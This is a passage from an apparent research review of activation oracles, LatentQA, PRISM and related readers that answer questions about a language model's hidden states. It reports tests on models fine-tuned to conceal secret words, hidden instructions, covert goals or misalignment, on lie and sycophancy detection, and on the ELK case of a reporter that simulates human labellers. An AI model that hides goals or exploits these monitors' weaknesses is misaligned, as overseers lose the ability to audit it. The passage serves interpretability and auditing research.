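But little of the advantage in the patching task came from reading the vector. When Li and colleagues trained the copies without the vector, the copies' accuracy fell by only three or four points, and they still beat the other model, which did receive it. A copy starts with the subject's own tendencies, so it can often predict the subject's answer from the prompt alone. In the hint task, it can take an even simpler shortcut by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself, because its answer will usually be the one the subject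 would have given. This gives a copy privileged access to the subject's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that a copy is better at reading hidden states.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the same pair of models on a broader task and found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, as in the randomNum example. Each model trained on 23,944 examples about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as a trained copy of that other model did. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well or slightly better without any training on the task.

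They are unsure why their result differs. Privileged access may be fragile, or both models may have needed more data to learn how the subject generally behaves before any advantage could appear. The shortcut in the hint task may also explain the difference. To use it here, a copy would have to work out how editing the prompt would change its long responses, then reply with a single word. Since neither model received hidden states, the result does not show whether a copy reads them better.

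### Separating the explanations

The most useful missing control is a copy of the subject that, like the larger reader, receives vectors in unfamiliar coordinates. Researchers could put a random projection between Llama 3.1 8B and its copy, then train both in the same way as the 70B model. If the copy's score on full hidden states fell from 50.6 to near 12.6, its lead would be due to familiar coordinates rather than to being the same model. If the score stayed high, the copy would have some advantage that doesn't depend on familiar coordinates.

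To test the effect of size, researchers need readers that are equally unrelated to the subject model. For example, they could have Llama 3.1 8B and 70B each describe Qwen3 8B, after training each reader's projection in full and checking that the two fit about equally well on new text.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes close to this second design. It uses Qwen3 models of four sizes to answer questions about single hidden states from layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its adapter has about 241 million parameters in the standard version, far more than a linear projection, and turns each hidden state into 64 input vectors. The adapter first trains alone, learning to make the frozen reader reproduce the original text. The adapter and the reader then train together to answer questions. Leaving out the first stage lowered every score, which again suggests that alignment is important.

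| Reader of Llama 3.1 8B | Word overlap with the correct answer | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.283 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.296 | 0.388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (same model as the subject) | 0.286 | 0.379 |

With this much alignment training, using a copy of the subject as the reader gave only a small advantage. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 4B at reading Llama's hidden states by only 0.012 in word overlap (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.022), even though the Qwen reader was half the size. When the subject was Gemma 3 4B, its copy and Qwen3 4B differed by 0.004, and the interval included zero. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen reader scored slightly higher than the subject's copy on both measures, although the paper gives no significance test for that comparison.

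Larger readers therefore did somewhat better here, unlike the 70B model in Li and colleagues' experiment. The improvement was clearest on questions about facts and on one-sentence summaries, while performance on simple classification barely changed with size. Many of the factual questions were about people, places and works from Wikipedia, so, as with Vicuna 13B, some of the gain may come from facts that the larger readers already knew.

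## Activation Oracles: language models trained to answer questions about hidden states

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* builds on LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's 2024 method for training a language model to answer questions about hidden states. Barez and colleagues explain that LatentQA, unlike a Patchscope, fine-tunes the reader model on this task, so hidden states are no longer an unfamiliar kind of input.

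Each training example consists of hidden states, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes a control prompt that gives the subject some trait, such as talking like a pirate, and writes questions and answers about that trait. The subject runs on a conversation that includes the control prompt, and the researchers save its hidden states. The reader receives these states and a question like "What is the assistant's tone?", but not the control prompt. Training makes the right answer more probable. In some examples the states come only from the user's message, which need not mention the trait. The reader then depends on information that the subject's attention modules have carried there from the control prompt.

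In the tests reported in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B's word-overlap score for reading its own hidden states from 0.07 with the untrained Patchscope to 0.285.

### Detecting lies with a reader from another family

In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) tried readers unrelated to the subject model. The subject was Llama 3.1 8B, and the readers were Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and InternLM2.5 (7 billion), both smaller than the subject. Phi-2's vectors have 2,560 entries and Llama's have 4,096, so some adapter is necessary, but the paper doesn't describe one.

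Costarelli and colleagues trained the readers on yes-or-no questions about up to four things: the sentiment of film reviews, the emotion in a comment, the language of a text, and the sentiment of reviews in six languages. They then asked the readers whether Llama was lying, which no training example had covered. The test used 380 questions that Llama could answer only from its prompt, so a false answer contradicted the prompt.

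After training on film reviews alone, Phi-2 detected lies with an accuracy of 0.75. Training on all four data sets gave about 0.65, and leaving out the multilingual reviews lowered that to about 0.5, chance level. The untrained Phi-2 scored about 0.2. Half the correct answers were "yes", so a score that low probably means it often output neither "yes" nor "no". Each figure is an average of only two runs, so some of the differences between data sets may be noise.

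Costarelli and colleagues conclude that their readers generalise better than probes, but they report no probe accuracies. They could easily have checked this by training a linear probe on the film reviews and applying it to the lies, since the reader that did so well was trained only on those reviews.

### How an Activation Oracle reads a hidden state

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) set out to train readers that could answer almost any question about a model's hidden states. They trained oracles for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads and has the same size, so the results don't show whether a larger reader would do better.

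The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the hidden states came from, one question mark as a placeholder for each hidden state, and the question itself. With three hidden states, it might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the hidden state h at each placeholder changes to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the subject's hidden state and ‖v‖ is its length. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (80, 60), which has length 100. Dividing v by its length gives (0.8, 0.6), and multiplying by 5 gives (4, 3), so h′ = (7, 7).

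The formula lets the oracle take vectors of any size, including hidden states from different layers and differences between two hidden states. But v = (8, 6) would also give (7, 7), so the oracle receives only the direction of v, whereas a linear probe also receives its length. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector because LatentQA's approach of replacing h altogether, when used at this layer, made the oracle's activations grow 100,000 times longer during training.

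The oracles trained on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a system prompt, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A language model |
| Yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this statement true?" | 336,000 | Seven labelled data sets |
| Predicting the text just before or after the hidden states | 600,000 | The text itself |

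Because the third task needs no labels, researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training used LoRA for the three open models. Qwen3 8B took about 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, and Llama 3.3 70B took about 90 hours of computing, spread over four of the newer H200 chips.

### Finding what a model conceals

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. The oracles had trained only on the original models, and the secrets never appeared in readable form in the text the fine-tuned models processed. For each kind of secret, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts.

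In the secret-word test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives clues to a word such as "moon" but never states it. The researchers demanded the word, saved the hidden states from the exchange, and asked the oracle "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time. The best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens, got 4%. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens score highest. The oracle did noticeably better when it received only the hidden state at the start of the assistant's turn.

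The hidden-constraint test used Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt contains an instruction written in base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and the model follows the instruction without disclosing it. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. Prompting the model recovered more than either method, and the most effective prompts had it continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

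For the user-gender test, Gemma 2 9B had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny having this information. Random guessing would score 50%. The oracle again beat the best earlier internal method, which used sparse autoencoders. But an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second best. An oracle trained on the full mixture was much less sensitive to the learning rate.

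The fourth test was to identify what fine-tuning had changed in a model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They then asked both the original and the fine-tuned model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's. The oracle described the differences ten times. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read the descriptions and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about.

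The proposals averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method for reading such differences and slightly better than with questioning the models alone. A score of 2 means the agent named the right topic. Higher scores required it to notice that the model was misaligned, but five of the six models hardly misbehaved outside their topic, so there was little more to find. The earlier method needs about 100 trial runs per model to set its steering strength. The oracle needed no adjustment, even though it had never been trained on differences. *The Model Organism Lottery*, also from 2026, has since used oracles in this way on models with only 1 billion parameters.

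### The effect of more varied training data

To see which data mattered, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on the LatentQA questions alone, then added the classification data, then the text prediction. They compared the oracles on 12 combinations of subject and test. The full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

The full mixture is also larger, so they ran a fairer comparison on Qwen3 8B with 400,000 examples each. The oracle whose data included text prediction did better on most tests, even though that task made up 60% of its examples, leaving fewer for questions and answers. Increasing the total to a million examples helped further. Both variety and quantity seem to matter, but not every addition helped overall. Training on 180,000 questions about sparse autoencoder features slightly improved results on some classification tasks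 and slightly worsened them on some of the auditing tests.

One of the harder tests used models fine-tuned on the biographies of 100 fictional people. The subject model processed only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to answer questions about that person, such as their favourite food. For the open models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture. Claude 3.5 Haiku's oracle reached 35%, but the mixture made no clear difference to its accuracy. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly, so their oracles failed to recover most of what they had learned about these people.

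Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the method, again with Qwen3 8B reading itself. They suspected that the LatentQA data encouraged vague and invented answers, because many of its questions concern details of a prompt that are hard to recover from the hidden states. They replaced this data with questions from a language model, which split a written chain of reasoning in two and asked about the second half. The oracle had to answer from the hidden states of the first half. This raised the score on their own benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance level. Further changes, such as reading five neighbouring layers at once, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues nonetheless call the gain in capability marginal, and value the new oracle more for its clearer and more specific answers.

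### PRISM: recovering a list of instructions

An oracle usually returns one short answer, which doesn't suit a model following several instructions at once. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a reader to list all the instructions. The main subject model is Qwen3.5 9B. The reader reuses the subject's weights with a LoRA correction and a learned projection, so the two models are again the same size. It receives the layer-16 hidden states for the last 128 tokens of the subject's response, without a question.

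The reader first learned to reproduce instruction lists for about 280,000 prompts. This was a poor training signal by itself, because it penalised a correct instruction in different words. In a second stage, the reader therefore generated several lists for each response, a language model judged them, and training favoured the lists with the higher reward:

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

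Coverage is the share of the real instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of the list that is false. Suppose a prompt contains five instructions and the reader lists four, of which three are right and one is invented. Coverage is 0.6 and hallucination is 0.25, which gives a reward of 0.5. The length penalty applies only to lists shorter than half or longer than one and a half times the correct length.

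The test set had 1,000 prompts. Half contained ordinary tasks or constraints on role and style. The other half contained either an instruction planted in a document or a goal the model was told to conceal. The last column of the table includes only this second half.

| Reader | Coverage, all instructions | Coverage, planted or covert |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| PRISM, first stage only | 0.691 | 0.672 |
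| GPT-5.5, reading only the response text | 0.590 | 0.546 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.536 | 0.448 |
| LatentQA | 0.442 | 0.356 |

Gressel and colleagues retrained the oracle and the LatentQA reader on Qwen3.5 9B, but kept each one's original kinds of data. PRISM was the only one of the three trained to write instruction lists, which must explain part of its lead. GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, did better than the oracle without access to any hidden states. For ordinary prompts, the response often makes the instruction obvious.

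To find out where PRISM's information came from, Gressel and colleagues kept the response fixed and blocked its tokens from attending to the prompt while collecting the hidden states. Coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538, so much of what PRISM recovers is available from the response alone, and the rest depends on information that attention brings in from the prompt. Coverage fell slightly for ordinary tasks, from 0.977 to 0.930, and by about half for covert goals, from 0.646 to 0.328. These figures only roughly separate the two sources, because blocking attention also produces hidden states unlike those PRISM trained on.

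PRISM also recovered 62% of the harmful instructions in a set of 1,500 attack prompts, all of which the subject had refused. PRISM therefore lists instructions that the hidden states carry information about, whether or not the subject acts on them.

### Reading a different model

Most oracles from 2026 still read the model they started from. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is the main exception. It includes the 14-billion-parameter reader of an 8-billion-parameter subject, as well as several readers smaller than their subjects. One of these, Qwen3 4B, read Llama 3.1 8B and, through separate adapters, three other models. Its answers scored 0.266 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.269 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.299 for Yi 1.5 34B, so of these three it did best on the largest.

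A reader trained to answer questions about one subject can answer them about another if it is given a new adapter. When the researchers froze a Qwen reader trained on Qwen3 4B and fitted only a new adapter for Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.257, compared with 0.274 with full training. This saves some work, but each subject and layer still needs its own adapter.

### Comparison with linear probes

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification data sets not used in training, with tasks such as identifying a text's language or a headline's subject. They compared the oracles with Patchscopes and with oracles trained on less data, but not with linear probes. For the fictional biographies, they had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe.

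Bauer and colleagues made the most direct comparison between oracles and linear probes. They trained oracles narrowly on a set of difficult tasks about chains of reasoning, and the oracles consistently matched the probes but never significantly outperformed them. They mention this as practical advice and give no scores for individual tasks, but it suggests that an oracle's billions of extra parameters add little when labels exist for a single property.

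These comparisons also depend on the measure. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues ranked the examples by how much more probable "Yes" was than "No", it had an AUROC of 0.83. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also compares scores when it uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is under evaluation. It uses the scores of the words "evaluation" and "deployment", and asks the question with the words in both orders.

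A more powerful reader should have an advantage where the property is not linear. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) studies versions of GPT-2 and Llama that do intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of words. On a task involving the relation between a hidden state and a candidate answer, a linear probe stayed at chance, while a trained reader was right 76% and 74% of the time. This is probably because, as in the exclusive-or example, a weighted sum cannot test whether the state and the candidate belong together. Small non-linear probes closed part of the gap but still trailed the reader by 4 to 18 points on the paper's tasks. Specialised readers remained slightly ahead at predicting whether the model's reasoning would be correct.

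A new linear probe needs tens to hundreds of labelled examples, while a trained oracle needs only a question. Anthropic, where several of the researchers behind the oracles work, therefore hopes that oracles can serve as probes on demand. However, each subject model requires a one-time training run, which included 336,000 labelled classification examples in the original recipe, and each answer takes much more computation. A linear probe does 4,096 multiplications to read one hidden state of Qwen3 8B. An oracle of the same size as Qwen3 8B does roughly 8 billion for every token it processes, about two million times as many. Anthropic notes that a single answer takes more computation than producing the hidden state did.

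One might expect oracles to outperform probes on unfamiliar data, and the auditing tests are encouraging. But none of these studies trained a probe and an oracle on the same labelled examples and then tested both on a new distribution.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that more relevant training can even make an oracle worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B to each conceal one of five words, and trained oracles of the same size on different versions. In the clearest case, an oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. This last oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but did not help with the training questions.

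Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the subjects' hidden states. The probes had an easier task, because they chose among five words while the oracles had to produce one, and they may have learned to recognise each fine-tuned model rather than its word. But Bersia and Gaintseva also applied probes to the failing oracles' hidden states and could still decode the secret word, so the information had reached the oracles but didn't appear in their answers.

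## Whether the answer comes from the hidden state or from the reading model

The failing oracles in Bersia and Gaintseva's study received a secret word and did not name it. The opposite failure is harder to notice, because the answer is right but owes little to anything the subject computed. Suppose the subject processes a sentence about paella, and a reader has to name the dish's country of origin from the hidden states. It could answer "Spain" for any of these reasons:

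- The subject has linked paella to Spain, and the hidden states contain that link.
- The hidden states contain the word "paella", and the reader supplies the country from its own knowledge. This is text inversion.
- The reader guesses from the question alone, since Spain is a common answer.

All three earn the same score.

### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA. (The lead author is not the Li who trained Llama 70B to describe Llama 8B.) Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B each read their own hidden states, so the reader and the subject were the same size. The readers had to recall six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or a product's maker, after the subject processed a short text mentioning the country or product. The baseline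 was an ordinary copy of the same model, given the text and the question but no hidden states.

| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA reader | Hidden states of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscope | Hidden state of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These are average accuracies. The Patchscope figures are unstable, since running the same Llama evaluation in a different order raised the accuracy from 0.38 to 0.49, which is still below the baseline. On athletes' sports, the LatentQA reader beat the baseline on Llama (0.84 to 0.76) but scored below it on Ministral (0.78 to 0.83).

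A researcher who can read the input therefore learns nothing extra from these readers on these tasks. The readers may still have used the subject's knowledge. Reader and subject started as the same model and had learned the same currencies, so no score on this test could show which model's knowledge produced the answer.

### Recovering the text from the hidden states

Li and colleagues next checked whether the hidden states contain enough of the text for the shortcut to work. They trained a copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce the input from layer-15 hidden states, then tested it on the texts from the fact-recall task. With the hidden states of all tokens, it scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between word sequences. With only the last token's state, it scored 6, and T5-Base, a far smaller model, scored 13. From that single state, T5-Base reconstructed "after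 moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". It kept the year and the kind of sentence but substituted another plausible stadium.

They then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama. With the all-token reconstructions, its average accuracy on the six tasks was again 0.64. Text inversion is therefore enough to produce the LatentQA reader's score, although this doesn't prove that the reader works that way.

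*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) turns the shortcut into a method. An inverter reconstructs the input text from the last token's hidden state without seeing any question. Qwen3 32B then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a person can check whether a mistake was already in the reconstruction. The inverter is first trained to reproduce the input word for word, then trained further to favour reconstructions that keep the gist, the details, and the names and numbers.

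With Llama 3.1 8B as the subject, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen inverter scored 0.62, while the best reader that answered questions directly, a copy of the subject, scored 0.49. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small as the subject, the 4-billion-parameter inverter scored 0.64 and the best direct reader scored 0.52. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Qwen3 32B is larger than either subject and also supplied the training rewards. The reconstructions were also often clumsy. In more than a third of those for Llama, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

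Still, text inversion seems to be a good way to find out what text a subject model was given. It becomes a problem when a researcher takes the answer as evidence of what the model has inferred.

### Giving the subject and the reader different knowledge

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. They fine-tuned subject models on 36,000 biographies and interviews about these people. Each subject model then processed "My name is" followed by a name, and a reader that had not been trained on the biographies answered questions about the person. They used three versions of the facts. The table gives accuracies for naming the country, with Llama as both subject and reader.

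| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscope | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan, cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France, skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria, Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the plausible facts, the LatentQA reader is twice as accurate as the text-only baseline, but it fails when the name no longer indicates the country. When Li and colleagues gave it hidden states from the subject trained on shuffled facts, it still named the country from the original, plausible facts 94% of the time. Its answers came from the stereotype associated with the name rather than from the facts the subject was trained on.

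However, the stereotype may have come from the subject's hidden state rather than the reader's weights. The subject is also a Llama, and its hidden state for "Mohammad Aziz" may still contain an association with Pakistan from its original training. The zeros for invented facts are also ambiguous. The subject could recall 50% to 92% of these facts when prompted, depending on the attribute, but it may retrieve someone's favourite food only when prompted for it. In that case, the states for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" would not encode a favourite food.

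Li and colleagues tested this with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. Linear probes averaged 0.25 on people left out of their training. Guessing one of ten equally common answers would score 0.10, so the probes' result is only weak evidence that the states contain the facts.

The last experiment is the most relevant to large readers, although both models again had 8 billion parameters. The reader had learned facts about invented people that the subject had not. A faithful reader would score zero, but the LatentQA reader's accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 across the six attributes. It averaged 0.27, slightly above the 0.24 it scored when the subject had learned the facts. Some of this must be guessing, because there were so few possible answers. Whether by guessing or from memory, the reader produced facts about the subject's input that the subject had never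 learned, and a larger reader will have learned many more such facts.

### Activation Oracles on safety-relevant tasks

The readers in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* and the Activation Oracles were better trained than the readers in that study. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter subject and an oracle of the same size. The oracles answered 77 questions about the subject's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and a language model judged 49% of the answers vague or generic. When pressed for specifics, the oracles often invented them. During a problem about arranging plates, for example, an oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

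Three tasks were designed so that recovering nearby text would not help:

- In the arithmetic task, the oracle had to predict the subject's answer before the subject had written any of it. It kept answering "10" and "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369.
- In the sycophancy task, the subject had changed its answer to suit the user but gave other reasons in its written reasoning. The oracle separated these responses from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, though the researchers tested it on its own training data.
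- In the missing-information task, the oracle read states from identical phrases, such as "No, because it's a", in responses to complete and incomplete problems. It gave the same verdict for both in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported a gap 59% of the time when there was none.

The third failure is evidence against the oracle only if the subject model's hidden states encoded the gap. A linear probe trained on the same states could have tested whether they did.

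The oracles did better at explaining why the subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Across some 2,300 such moments, about 10% of their answers were correct and specific. But a language model that read only the preceding text could also give about half of these answers. In 15 cases, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the subject changed course for a different reason, while the words at the probed position stayed the same. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that position. In one case, its explanation changed from algebraic identities to checking digits, and "units digit" appeared just before the probed position.

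Questions about topics that Qwen censors, such as the Tiananmen protests, exposed the other shortcut. The oracle was a copy of Qwen, so it could answer from facts in its own weights instead of reading the hidden states. On some prompts it revealed more without hidden states than with them, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

One positive result is hard to explain by text inversion. The researchers added a weak "pirate" steering vector to the subject model, which left its text almost unchanged. A language model reading the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did.

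### Better training and repeated sampling

Bauer and colleagues built their improved oracles in response to these findings, using Qwen3 8B as both subject and reader. They added training questions about reasoning the subject has not yet written, to try to rule out text inversion. With all their changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance level, so vagueness remains a serious problem.

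They also argue that some of the original tests underestimated the oracles, partly because of the tendency to answer "No" described earlier. That tendency can't fully explain the sycophancy result, because an AUROC of 0.60 already accounts for such a bias, but the two studies also used different models and prompts. The amount of input matters too. When asked why the subject was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the final hidden state and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3 8B that had read the full text. This is encouraging, although only the oracle had been trained to answer such questions.

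Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree can filter out many invented ones. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence on this task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For free-text answers, agreement among twenty samples worked best. If the auditor could list the possible answers beforehand, having the oracle score each one worked better.

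Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The oracle that output "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem was consistent, and a reader that reliably recovers the text or repeats a stereotype will also produce consistent answers.

### Translating the subject or simulating a person

A theoretical argument that predates these readers explains why better training data cannot always solve this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" In this report's terms, the predictor is the subject and the reporter is the reader.

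People can label training examples only when they can tell what happened, so two different reporters fit the labels. The direct translator translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. The human simulator extracts the predicted video and computes what a person watching it would believe.

| Event | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
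| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera's picture | No | Yes | Unreliable |

Only the first two rows can supply trustworthy training data, and neither reporter makes errors on those rows, so more examples of the same kind would add nothing to either one's loss. If people sometimes mislabel the third kind of event, training will favour the simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

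Using a larger reporter doesn't determine which function it learns either, since it can still represent both. The extra capacity may even help the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person plan the tampering and label the result, so that the labels include tricks an ordinary viewer would miss. A simulator with enough computing power could check for every trick a person might think of, and so match these labels too. It would fail only on tampering that relies on something people don't understand, and no one can label those cases.

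Another approach is to limit the reporter's size, which favors the translator only if it is smaller than the simulator. This is plausible because the simulator needs a complete model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours. The argument for weak probes is similar. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator's size depends only on how people think, whereas the dictionary may grow with the predictor's complexity. For a complex enough predictor, a size limit would select the simulator. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so their examples describe what could go wrong, not what they expect to happen.

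In both text inversion and human simulation, the reader recovers what the subject was given or is about to show, then reasons about it independently. But a model doing text inversion may contain more knowledge than a person has.

### Quirky language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a testable version of the problem. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he marks 23 + 45 = 78 as true. They made 96 subjects by fine-tuning eight base models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 such tasks. The readers were linear probes with at most roughly ten thousand weights.

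In the main test, they trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, the kind that people could check. They then applied the probes to Bob's hardest questions, where the subject's output was wrong by design. The measure was the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor at 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling at 0.87. The best kind of probe, which compared the hidden states after a "true" and a "false" answer, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when only the context changed from Alice to Bob and the difficulty did not.

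As in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest answers could have learned to track either the truth or the model's output. They mostly tracked the truth in the middle layers but sometimes tracked the output in later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as the best layer's probe.

The two methods that learn without labels did worse with more data. Both recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy examples, but only 15% and 36% when fitted to all examples. A separate detector, trained on normal probe outputs for Alice's easy questions, could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It can flag unusual behavior in the subject without determining the right answer. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the probing experiment on recurrent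 networks, an older architecture, with similar success.

These results show that a small probe trained on easy cases can pick out the truth, at least when the errors follow simple rules that the subject learned late. They don't carry over to a large reader, because a capable language model could recover "23 + 45 = 78" from the hidden states and do the sum itself. It would then get all of Bob's questions right, whether or not the subject still represented the correct answer.

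### Controls for a capable reader

Each of these experiments suggests a check that a study of a language-model reader should include.

1. Remove the hidden states, or replace them with states from an unrelated input. Any accuracy that survives comes from the question and the reader's own knowledge. Shuffled states are the fairer test, because a reader may behave oddly when it receives nothing.
2. Give the text to a model of the same size, with the same training and the same number of attempts. On the shuffled facts, Patchscopes scored 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, which looked like a success. A text-only model scored 0.19 on both when it also had one attempt per layer.
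3. Teach the subject facts that contradict the reader's, and score the answers against both sets. A linear probe should first confirm that the hidden states contain the new facts, since otherwise a failure says nothing about the reader.
4. Change the part of the hidden state that supposedly carries the answer. The reader's answer should change to match, and so should the subject's behaviour. If only the reader's answer changes, the information is there but the subject may not use it.

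A reading model can pass the first check by giving answers that depend on the hidden state but don't describe it. After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discussed proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

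Text inversion can't explain the results of two other tests. One, a stricter form of the second check, keeps the text the same and varies the model being read. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran identical text through three versions of a model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word, and the reader named the word each version was hiding. The other test uses a hidden state that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combined the hidden states of three words in an analogy, and readers often named the fourth word, which appeared in none of the inputs. At the best position, they did so in 91% to 95% of the descriptions that mentioned neither the second nor the third word.

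The text-only model and the conflicting facts matter more as the reader grows. A larger reader contains more information that the subject lacks, and it can infer more from the same recovered text, so its score can rise even if it extracts nothing more from the hidden state. It may also recover the text better, but the evidence is mixed. After one round of preference training, Zhao and colleagues' inverters scored 0.41 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.47 with 4 billion and 0.51 with 8 billion, but after further rounds the 4-billion-parameter inverter scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

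The text-only model therefore has to be the same size as the reader. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter reader scores 0.60 and a text-only model of that size scores 0.50, while at 70 billion parameters the scores are 0.75 and 0.72. The larger reader is more accurate, but the hidden states add only 0.03 to its score, compared with 0.10 for the smaller reader. The test with shuffled states also has to be repeated at each reader size, because a larger reader guesses better from the question alone. Intervention is equally important at every size, because whether the subject uses the information doesn't depend on the reader.

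## Natural language autoencoders: testing a description by rebuilding the hidden state

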